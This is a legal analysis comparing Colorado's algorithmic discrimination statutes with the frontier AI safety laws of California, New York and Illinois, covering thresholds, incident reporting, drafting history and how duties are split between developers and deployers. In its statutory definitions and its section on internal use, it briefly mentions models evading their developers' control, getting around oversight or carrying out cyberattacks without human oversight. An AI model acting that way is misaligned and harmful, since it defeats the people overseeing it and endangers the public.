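# From algorithmic discrimination statutes to frontier AI laws: which legal devices carried over in the US states

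## The two kinds of state AI law and the statutes compared

US state legislatures have written two kinds of broad AI statute since 2024. Algorithmic discrimination statutes regulate AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, to keep those decisions from disfavoring people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Frontier AI laws regulate the few companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, because those models might contribute to a catastrophe. Colorado enacted the leading discrimination statute in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier laws in 2025 and 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* places the frontier laws "upstream" in the supply chain, where companies build models, and Colorado's approach "downstream", where businesses use AI in decisions about people.

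### A loan and a weapon

Suppose an online lender buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company. The tool scores applicants partly on how long they have lived at one address, so it marks down recent immigrants, although neither company intended this. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (the 2024 Colorado Act) addresses cases like this. Section 6-1-1701(3) lists eight fields of "consequential decision": education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A tool that makes such a decision, or is a substantial factor in making it, is a high-risk AI system. This remains true if a loan officer reads the score and then decides, because under § 6-1-1701(11) any AI output used as a basis for the decision counts as a substantial factor.

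Under § 6-1-1701(1), algorithmic discrimination means unlawful differential treatment or impact, so the tool's impact on people of some national origins could qualify even if nobody intended it. Whether that impact is unlawful depends on older civil rights law. The act gave both the software company, as developer, and the lender, as deployer, a duty of reasonable care. The harm is modest for each person, spread over many people and many months, and partly reversible, because a refused applicant could get reasons, correct wrong data and appeal under § 6-1-1703(4)(b).

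Now suppose someone asks a general-purpose model for help with a dangerous pathogen, and the model gives expert-level help. No business is making a decision about the eventual victims, so they have nothing to appeal. To prevent the harm, the state has to act before the model is released, and the company that trained the model is the party in a position to test it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, takes that approach. Under § 22757.12(a), the largest developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations they apply and how they review both before release. The New York and Illinois laws have the same core requirements. None of the three laws contains, in its operative sections, a general duty of care like Colorado's. A developer violates them by failing to publish, report, tell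 the truth or follow its own framework, but not simply by building a dangerous model.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California (§ 22757.11(c)), New York (§ 1420(3)) and Illinois (§ 5) define catastrophic risk in practically identical words. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a company, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will contribute in a material way to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also come about by one of three routes:

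- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or its user.

The definition does not cover what the federal government lawfully does, or information that the public could already find in much the same form without using a foundation model. It also leaves out harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model contributed materially to that harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

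Under these limits, a model that repeats what a published textbook contains falls outside the pathogen example. A series of ten attacks that each injure 20 people is also excluded, because no single incident injures more than 50 people. A $2 billion cyberattack seems to be excluded if a human hacker directs the model, because the cyberattack provision applies only when no human meaningfully oversees it. A lending tool is excluded however many applicants it harms, so the two kinds of law barely overlap in the harms they address.

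### The four statutes

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Colorado Act on May 17, 2024. It covered any developer or deployer of a high-risk AI system that did business in the state, regardless of revenue or computing power, although deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip some paperwork if they met certain conditions (§ 6-1-1703(6)). Banks and credit unions could count as compliant if their regulators examined them under rules at least as strict (§ 6-1-1705(8)). The duties were due to start on February 1, 2026, but the legislature later moved the date to June 30 (Lowenstein Sandler). On May 14, 2026, after a federal lawsuit and heavy industry criticism, Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced the act (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Its duties therefore never took effect, and nearly all the evidence about the act comes from its text.

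Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. It targets catastrophic risk and covers developers of frontier models, with heavier duties for large developers. No clause limits it to companies or models in California, so it may apply to developers elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. It is the only one of the four statutes that companies had to obey during 2026.

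Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after she and legislative leaders had agreed on amendments (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). In March 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* made those amendments by replacing the original article with a new one, General Business Law §§ 1420–1429. The amended act covers the same developers and catastrophic risks as SB 53, but only for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York (§ 1425), and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities (§ 1426). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

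Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on July 6, 2026. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) described it as modeled on the California and New York laws, and the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* support this, since they cover the same companies and target the same harm. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard because developers will operate in all of them. That seems right for the provisions the laws share. Where they differ, a company that operates in all three states must meet the strictest, which is usually Illinois's.

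### Computing power and revenue

Two numbers determine which companies the frontier laws cover. The first is the amount of computation used to train a model. A frontier model is a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic calculations). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past this threshold, so the laws can cover it before the model is finished.

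The main argument for the test is that a company can forecast the number of operations, so it can know before it trains a model whether the law will apply. But the number of operations is a crude proxy for danger. The California Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and could need further legislation. Under § 22757.14, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, first by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

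The revenue test then divides frontier developers into two tiers. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must also publish a framework and summarize their risk assessments. Only large ones face the civil penalties in § 22757.15 of SB 53, § 1427 of the RAISE Act and § 25 of the engrossed Illinois bill, the version that one chamber of the General Assembly passed to the other. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still report critical safety incidents, for example, but faces no fine under those sections if it doesn't.

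The original RAISE Act used training cost instead of revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. The definition also covered models that a developer distilled from such a model (for instance, by training on its outputs) for more than $5 million. A "large developer" was a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

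Morrison Foerster describes the change to revenue as a narrowing, but it narrows the law for start-ups and widens it for some companies with high revenue. A company that spends $300 million of its investors' money on training and sells almost nothing was a large developer under the original RAISE Act and is not one under the rewrite. If a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million. A company with billions in revenue that trained such a model would have spent too little to be covered by the original, but the rewrite covers it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies would fall into that group.

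### Relatives of the Colorado model

Two other states took up the discrimination model. Texas enacted HB 149 in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It is narrower than Colorado's act because it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Disparate impact alone does not prove intent, so the lender above would probably face little risk under the Texas law. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which was closer to Colorado's act, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.

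Colorado's replacement law, the 2026 Colorado Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, a date Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) still listed in mid-November. The act keeps the distinction between developers and deployers and covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), it drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk program, the self-report to the attorney general and the affirmative defense.

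### Seven devices and two tests

A device is a part of a statute that a drafter can reuse in a statute on another subject. It sets out who must do what, by when, and what happens if they do not. For example, the duty to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering algorithmic discrimination is a device, because a drafter could substitute a different harm and keep the rest. "Algorithmic discrimination" itself is not a device, since it names a harm.

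The discrimination statutes and related statutes contain seven devices that a frontier law could use: separate duties for those who build a system and those who use it; a required risk-management program; a safe harbor (legal protection for a company that meets a stated standard); a duty to report discovered harm to the state; an independent audit; enforcement by the attorney general alone, without private lawsuits; and a cure period (time to fix a violation after notice and before the state may sue).

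| Device | 2024 Colorado Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of duties | Developers and deployers | Developers only, two tiers | Developers only, two tiers | Developers only, two tiers |
| Risk program | Deployer's internal program | Published framework | Published framework | Published framework, from 2028 |
| Safe harbor | Presumption of care; affirmative defense | Federal equivalent, incident reports only | Federal equivalent, incident reports only | Federal equivalent, whole act |
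| Harm reports | 90 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general; state office for missing filings | Attorney general; state agency for missing filings |
| Cure period | None | None | None | None |

The list includes audits and cure periods because related laws have them, although the 2024 Colorado Act did not. New York City's 2021 ordinance on automated hiring tools requires an independent bias audit, and Texas's HB 149 gives a company 60 days to cure a violation. Colorado's closest provision was a defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations while following a recognized risk framework (§ 6-1-1706(3)).

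Two tests apply to each device. The textual test is whether the provision carried over, meaning that a frontier law has a rule with the same kind of party, a similar trigger and a similar consequence. Shared vocabulary is not enough, and a close match does not prove copying, since two legislatures can write the same rule independently or take it from an older rule. The functional test is whether the device does its job in the new setting. Applying it requires knowing what that job was and whether the conditions the device relied on still hold.

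A device can pass one test and fail the other. Colorado's 90-day notice suited harm that a company finds by reviewing its past decisions, because the attorney general can still act for the people affected and for later applicants. If New York had copied the 90 days exactly, the notice would have passed the textual test but failed the functional one, because notice of a loose pathogen after three months would come too late to be useful.

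There is little evidence so far for the functional test. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the first public summary of incident reports under it is due from January 1, 2027 (§ 22757.13(g)). New York's first summary is due from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. Until then, most functional judgments must rest on the statutory text and on what is publicly known about how AI companies behave.

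## Were the provisions borrowed? The drafting record

Judging by most of the drafting record, the frontier laws did not adapt their devices from Colorado's AI statute. Colorado enacted that statute sixteen months before California enacted SB 53, and both laws require written risk programs and reports to the state. But California legislators had put several of the frontier devices into a bill two months before Colorado's bill appeared. Later frontier bills copied from that California bill and from each other, and their drafters named sources other than Colorado.

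Two statutes can resemble each other because one drafter copied or adapted the other's text (direct borrowing), because both drafters took a provision from an older law (common descent), or because each drafter reached a similar rule alone (independent invention). The best evidence of copying is an odd feature that both laws share and neither needed. Two laws with the same unusual list in the same order almost certainly share a source, but a shared requirement that companies report "promptly" is not evidence of copying.

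### The order of dates

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first California frontier bill, on February 7, 2024. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced Colorado's SB 24-205 on April 10. By then Wiener had already amended his bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had analyzed the amended version for a hearing on April 2.

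The original text of the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) already required a written safety protocol, reviewed annually, and incident reports to the state within 72 hours. It also allowed the attorney general to sue and provided for audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". Colorado's bill cannot have been the source of any of these provisions.

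The dates do not rule out borrowing. New York City's 2021 bias-audit ordinance predates SB 1047, so discrimination law in general could still have influenced that bill. California and New York legislators wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, when Colorado's act was already public.

### SB 1047 and its successors

SB 1047 regulated conduct much more directly than the laws that followed. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as help with a mass-casualty weapon or with cyberattacks that cause $500 million in damage. If it could, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely and follow a safety protocol. It could not begin training, or later release the model, while an unreasonable risk of critical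 harm remained. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. By that stage it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, created a Board of Frontier Models and required outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message he objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system is used in risky settings, for "critical decision-making" or with sensitive data. His reasoning resembles that of the Colorado act, which Governor Polis had signed four months earlier. If California's next bill had followed this objection, it might have looked much like Colorado's.

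Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) kept the focus on developers of general-purpose models. It recommended published risk assessments, mandatory incident reporting by developers, voluntary incident reporting by users, wider whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

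Wiener's SB 53 began in February 2025 largely as a whistleblower bill. He rewrote it after the report came out, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) records that he ended one announcement of the new text with the words "No liability." The September amendments cut much of what remained. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

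The revenue threshold went against the report's advice. The working group had cautioned that thresholds based on company size can miss small firms with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

New York's bill stayed closer to SB 1047 for longer. When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, his memo said AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that earlier amendments had removed the third-party review and the whistleblower section, and that Bores's office thought state labor law mostly covered whistleblowers. But the version lawmakers approved in June 2025 still prohibited a company from deploying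 a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or veto the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her approval memo, in which she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She and Bores settled on chapter amendments, a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill that changes it. The second bill removed the deployment ban and adopted most of California's text.

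| | SB 1047, as passed | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

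The penalties show how closely the original RAISE Act tracked SB 1047. The California bill capped penalties at 10 and 30 percent of a model's training cost, and it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. At that threshold, the caps equal New York's $10 million and $30 million, so New York's drafters probably converted the percentages into fixed sums.

Illinois legislators, who acted after California and New York, adopted the shared definitions and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also restored the outside audit that the other two states had dropped. In January 2026, MultiState predicted that safety advocates would push for audits in later laws, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois Act six months later.

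### Shared wording

The original RAISE Act repeats phrases from SB 1047 that its drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently. Both bills include "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights" (the numbers that a model learns in training) among reportable incidents. Both define the safety protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and SB 53 uses the same phrase to define its frontier AI framework.

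Text probably moved from New York to California as well. The original RAISE Act requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. SB 53 lists the same three items in the same order and adds a fourth, whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The February 2024 text of SB 1047 has no such list, so California took it either from New York or from a later draft of SB 1047 that New York had used.

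After the rewrite, the two states' provisions matched almost completely. The table compares three provisions with their nearest equivalents in Colorado's bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as rewritten | Colorado's 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct behind the harm | "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense" | "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense" | "unlawful differential treatment or impact" |
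| An event to report | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | A system "has caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, algorithmic discrimination" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 90 days after discovery |

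The words "theft by false pretense" are good evidence that New York borrowed from California. They fit California's penal code, which groups several older property crimes as theft. New York's penal law calls the general crime larceny, so a New York drafter working from New York law would probably have used that word. The deadline row shows that New York also kept some of its own bill. The "reasonable belief" wording comes from SB 1047 by way of the original RAISE Act and does not appear in SB 53.

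Colorado's text matches the frontier laws in two places. One is the definition of artificial intelligence. Colorado's bill describes a system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs", and SB 53 describes one that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". The similarity comes from a shared source, the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), rather than from one state copying the other. Colorado's version follows the OECD's wording. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that California's wording came from SB 1047, for which it combined the OECD's definition and similar international texts with elements from NIST in spring 2024.

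The other match is with a section of Colorado's bill that never became law. As introduced, the bill had a § 6-1-1604 on general-purpose models, which required their developers to keep documentation of a model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date, and input and output formats. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a similar list of intended uses, restrictions on use, release date and output formats. Colorado's list follows an annex of the European Union's AI Act almost item for item, and the Assembly committee named the EU act among SB 53's inspirations, so the two lists may share a source here too. But companies had also been publishing such details for years in the "model cards" that accompany new models, and that practice alone may explain California's list.

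### The sources the drafters named

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The committee's analysis also compares the bill with the RAISE Act. The passages it takes from the Working Group report draw lessons from other fields, using the tobacco industry's concealment of its own research as an argument for disclosure and cybersecurity as a model for protecting employees who report risks in good faith. For the computing threshold, the Judiciary Committee pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the same figure of 10^26 operations.

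Committee analyses do not list everything the drafters read, so the absence of Colorado from them is weaker evidence against borrowing than a denial would be. California legislators certainly knew about earlier policy work on algorithmic discrimination, since the Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 reproduced the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, including its call for disparity testing before and after a system goes into use. Yet SB 1047's only discrimination rule barred developers and cluster operators from discriminating unlawfully among customers in the price of their services or access to them.

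In their joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet also asked for two features of the discrimination statutes: rules that recognized companies further down the supply chain, and at least 60 days to cure a violation. The legislature enacted the bill without either, which makes it hard to believe that California was unconsciously imitating Colorado.

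The core duty, to publish a framework, most likely came from the companies themselves. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it tests models and strengthens safeguards as they become more capable, and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic had an interest in describing the law this way. But the dates support its claim, because it published the first version of that policy in September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

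### Older laws behind both groups

The rival explanation for the remaining similarities is that both groups of laws drew on the same earlier statutes. State legislators have spent two decades writing data-breach laws and, more recently, consumer privacy acts, and a drafter regulating a new technology will start from those.

The borrowing is clearest in Colorado's bill. As introduced, it made a violation an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer-protection statute. It denied individuals a right to sue in nearly the same words as Connecticut's 2022 privacy act. It also listed six factors for the attorney general to weigh before giving a company time to cure a violation, including the number of violations and whether "human or technical error" caused them. The Connecticut act lists the same six factors in the same order.

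SB 1047 also drew on this body of law. It required incident reports "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", the wording California's data-breach statute then used for notices to people whose data a company had lost. Its 72-hour limit also has precedents in data security. The EU's data protection regulation and the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services both set that limit for breach reports to regulators. The rewritten RAISE Act sends incident reports for frontier models to that same department.

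A common source in older laws does not explain every provision. No privacy act required a company to publish how it would keep a model from helping to build a weapon, and deriving that duty from breach notices would be a stretch. Where the older laws had nothing suitable, frontier drafters drew on company practice and each other's bills.

### Seven verdicts

None of the seven devices shows direct borrowing from Colorado or another discrimination statute. The copying took place within the frontier group.

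- Division of duties: independent invention, because SB 1047 left application developers and end users out of its definition of "developer" two months before Colorado's bill, and its successors never gave them duties.
- Risk program: independent invention, since the frontier framework grew out of company policies and SB 1047, although both kinds of law also look to NIST for guidance.
- Safe harbor: independent invention, because the frontier laws defer to equivalent federal rules, while Colorado rewarded a recognized risk program, much as Ohio's cybersecurity statute does.
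- Harm reports: common descent from data-breach notification, with a far shorter deadline on the frontier side.
- Independent audits: independent invention, since Illinois revived a requirement from earlier frontier bills and Colorado had none to lend, though New York City's ordinance leaves a small possibility of influence.
- Enforcement by the attorney general: common descent from consumer-protection and privacy law, where this arrangement was already familiar.
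- Cure period: no transfer of any kind, because California's legislature had a direct request for one and enacted SB 53 without it.

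## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

Both Colorado acts divide the job of preventing discrimination between the company that builds an AI system and the business that uses it. The frontier laws kept only the builder's side, regulating the company that trains the model and giving its customers no duties. They also use the word "deploy", but in a different sense from the Colorado acts.

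### Who knew what under the 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's 2024 Act defined deploying a high-risk AI system as using it (§ 6-1-1701(5)). A developer was a company that built an AI system, or deliberately changed one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. One company could be both a developer and a deployer.

The split matches what each company can know. In the example of the lender whose credit-scoring tool marks down recent immigrants, the software company knows which data trained the tool and how it performed in tests, but not who applies to this lender or what score the lender requires. Suppose 80 percent of US-born applicants and 70 percent of recent immigrants score above 600, while 50 percent and 25 percent score above 700. The gap is 10 percentage points with a cutoff of 600 and 25 with a cutoff of 700, and the lender chooses the cutoff. But the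 lender can't see why there is a gap unless someone tells it that the tool weighs length of residence.

The act therefore made the software company hand over what the lender lacked. Section 6-1-1702(2) listed the documents:

- a statement of foreseeable uses and of known harmful ones;
- summaries of the training data, and the system's known limitations, including discrimination risks;
- an account of how the company tested the system and what it did about bias;
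- instructions for using and monitoring the system;
- anything else the deployer needed to meet its own duties.

Under § 6-1-1702(3), the developer also had to supply material such as model cards, as far as feasible, so that the deployer could complete its yearly impact assessment.

The lender in turn had duties to the applicant under § 6-1-1703(4). Before the decision, it had to tell her that it was using such a system, describe the system in plain language and state its purpose. If it refused her, it had to explain how, and how much, the system contributed to the refusal, what types of data the system processed and where the data came from. The lender could hardly do this without the software company's documents, so her right to an explanation depended on the company providing them.

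The developer's duty of care was also limited to discrimination arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system, while the deployer's was not. If the lender had used the credit tool to screen job applicants, the lender would have borne most of the risk. Small deployers could skip their own impact assessments only if they kept to the uses the developer had disclosed and gave consumers the developer's assessment.

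This division of duties had two weaknesses. A developer could withhold trade secrets (§ 6-1-1702(6)), which might include the weight the tool gives to address history. And although a developer had to act on a deployer's credible report of discrimination, no section required the deployer to send one.

### Dividing fault in the 2026 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps both roles but reduces the information that must pass between them. Tatiana Rice concluded in *SB 189*, her comparison of the two acts for the Future of Privacy Forum, that the bill reduces the duties on each side to limited transparency. A developer must still describe the system's intended and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations and how to monitor it. The developer must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. This addition is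 sensible because a lender that studied the first version of a system may know little about the third.

The new § 6-1-1707 applies when someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws over a decision that an automated system materially influenced. The court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. Suppose the court awards a loan applicant $100,000 and finds the software company 60 percent at fault for building address history into the tool, and the lender 40 percent at fault for ignoring a warning in the documents. The software company owes $60,000 and the lender $40,000. The section does not create joint and several liability, which would let the applicant collect the whole sum from either company, but it preserves that rule where existing law provides it. Without joint and several liability, she might recover only $40,000 if the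 software company went bankrupt.

A developer shares liability only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The developer's documents therefore help set the limits of its liability, in addition to informing the lender. This gives a software company a reason to describe its intended uses narrowly, but a narrow manual won't help much if its sales staff advertise broader uses.

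The act also stops developers and deployers from using contracts to escape their share of liability. Many software contracts make one side pay the other's legal losses. Section 6-1-1707(7) voids such a clause where it covers a company's own discriminatory acts, and Holland & Knight (2026) warned that contracts with AI vendors therefore need immediate review. A developer that met its disclosure duties may still have the deployer cover claims from a use the developer never intended. Both companies may also buy insurance.

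It is less clear how often software companies will face these claims. Section 6-1-1707(1) provides that developers "may be held liable" under state discrimination laws, but § 6-1-1709 creates no new private right of action. Discrimination laws mostly cover employers, landlords and businesses that serve the public. Courts will have to decide whether a company that never dealt with the applicant can be sued under these laws.

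### "Deploy" in the frontier laws

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" in § 1420(5) as giving a third party access to a frontier model to use, change or copy it, or to combine it with other software. SB 53 has the same definition at § 22757.11(e), and the Illinois General Assembly repeated it in § 5 of its act. All three exclude giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so sending a model to an outside testing firm is not deployment. Illinois also excludes access given for research.

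In Colorado the lender is the deployer, while in New York the AI company deploys the model when it gives the lender access, and the law has no term for the lender's own use of it. A reseller that offers someone else's frontier model through its own app also deploys it under the New York definition, since it makes the model available to third parties. But the duties in §§ 1421 and 1422 apply to frontier developers, so the reseller has none of them.

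In New York and Illinois, the penalties for lacking a current disclosure statement almost certainly apply only to large frontier developers, because the relevant sections require only those developers to file one. The penalty provisions themselves are worded more broadly. Section 1428(5) allows New York's new oversight office to penalize "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current statement, and § 18(e) of the Illinois Act has nearly the same wording. Read alone, these provisions could cover a bank that operates a model.

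### What remains of the split

The nearest equivalent of Colorado's handover of information to deployers is the public transparency report. Under § 1421(3) of the RAISE Act, a frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the languages the model supports, along with its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer also includes its risk summaries. The developer can put all this in a model card, which the 2024 Colorado Act also named as a way to inform deployers.

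The two documents serve different readers, though. Colorado's developer had to give the deployer enough information to comply with its own duties. A frontier developer's customers have no such duties, so the report need not cover training data or explain how to monitor the model in use. A customer learns what the developer permits and, if the developer is large, some of what its tests found. Anything more depends on the contract. One advantage of the public report is that people with no contract, such as researchers and journalists, can read it.

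The two tiers of frontier developer do not replace the split between developers and deployers either. The tiers differ by revenue, and companies in both do the same kind of work, so neither group has information that the other needs. Customers still have a small role. Under § 1422(1), the New York office must set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, so a bank that sees a model do something alarming may report it but does not have to.

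New York also kept a provision on fault, though a much weaker one than Colorado's. Under § 1427(3) of the RAISE Act, nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. The clause preserves this argument but does not require a court to divide fault. It has little use in a suit by the attorney general, because a violation of the act does not depend on who caused the harm. It would matter more when victims sue under ordinary negligence law, which § 1424 leaves intact, though a developer could probably have made the argument there without the clause.

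The Illinois Act has no such clause. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, introduced in February 2026, would go well beyond New York's wording by shielding frontier developers from liability for critical harms. The act Governor Pritzker signed contains no liability shield, and its § 30 preserves existing rights and remedies.

### One model, two customers

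Suppose an AI company with $2 billion in revenue sells access to its frontier model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the company's servers. A Colorado bank uses the model to build a system that scores home loan applications. Another customer uses it to break into a payment processor, causing $1.5 billion in property damage.

Under Colorado law, the bank is a deployer from January 1, 2027, because the score materially influences a lending decision. It is not a developer, because § 6-1-1701(8) excludes companies that build a system only for internal purposes. The bank must notify applicants before using the system. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe the system's role and explain how to correct wrong data and ask for human review. It must provide that review as far as commercially reasonable. The bank can give this information in a notice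 it already sends under federal credit law, if that notice contains what Colorado requires (§ 6-1-1704(6)). The 2024 Act exempted banks whose regulators examined them under equivalent AI rules, but that exemption is gone.

The AI company has duties to the bank only if it counts as a developer. A company that makes a component is a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in such a system, but not if someone built the component in without its actual knowledge. If the contract mentions loan screening, the AI company must give the bank the documents described above, and it may share the fault if a refused applicant sues. If the bank signed up on standard terms and told no one about the loan screening, the AI company owes nothing. The applicant then also gets less information, because the bank must pass on details of the system and its inputs only to the extent that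 the developer supplied them (§ 6-1-1704(3)(b)).

The frontier laws add almost nothing for the bank or its applicants. The AI company must have published its transparency report, which the bank can read, but these laws place no duties on the bank.

The Colorado act does not apply to the cyberattack, which is not a decision about anyone's loan or job. The frontier laws required the AI company to assess the risk of such attacks before release, following its own framework. If the model carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight, the company must also report it to the state. If the attacker directed each step, the harm seems to fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and the company may not have to report it. The attacker has committed crimes but has not violated a frontier law. The payment processor has no claim under those laws and would have to sue under ordinary law,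 where the AI company could blame the attacker.

| | Loan screening by the bank | Cyberattack by another customer |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 Colorado Act: AI company | Documents for the bank, if it sold the model for this use | Nothing |
| 2026 Colorado Act: customer | Notice, explanation, correction and human review for applicants | Nothing |
| Frontier laws: AI company | Public transparency report | Risk assessment, public report and, if the event qualifies, an incident report to the state |
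| Frontier laws: customer | Nothing | Nothing |

### Harm before there is a customer

The best argument for regulating developers alone is that a catastrophe can begin before anyone else has the model. A developer's employee could use an unreleased model to design a pathogen, or the model could evade the developer's controls while running on the company's own network. A law that applied only once the model was sold would come too late in both cases.

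The frontier laws also cover a developer's internal use of its own models. A large frontier developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must review its safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally" (§ 1421(1) of the RAISE Act). It must also send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule (§ 1422(2)). The drafters had to mention internal use separately because they define "deploy" as providing a model to others, whereas Colorado's "deploy" means use and would already have included it.

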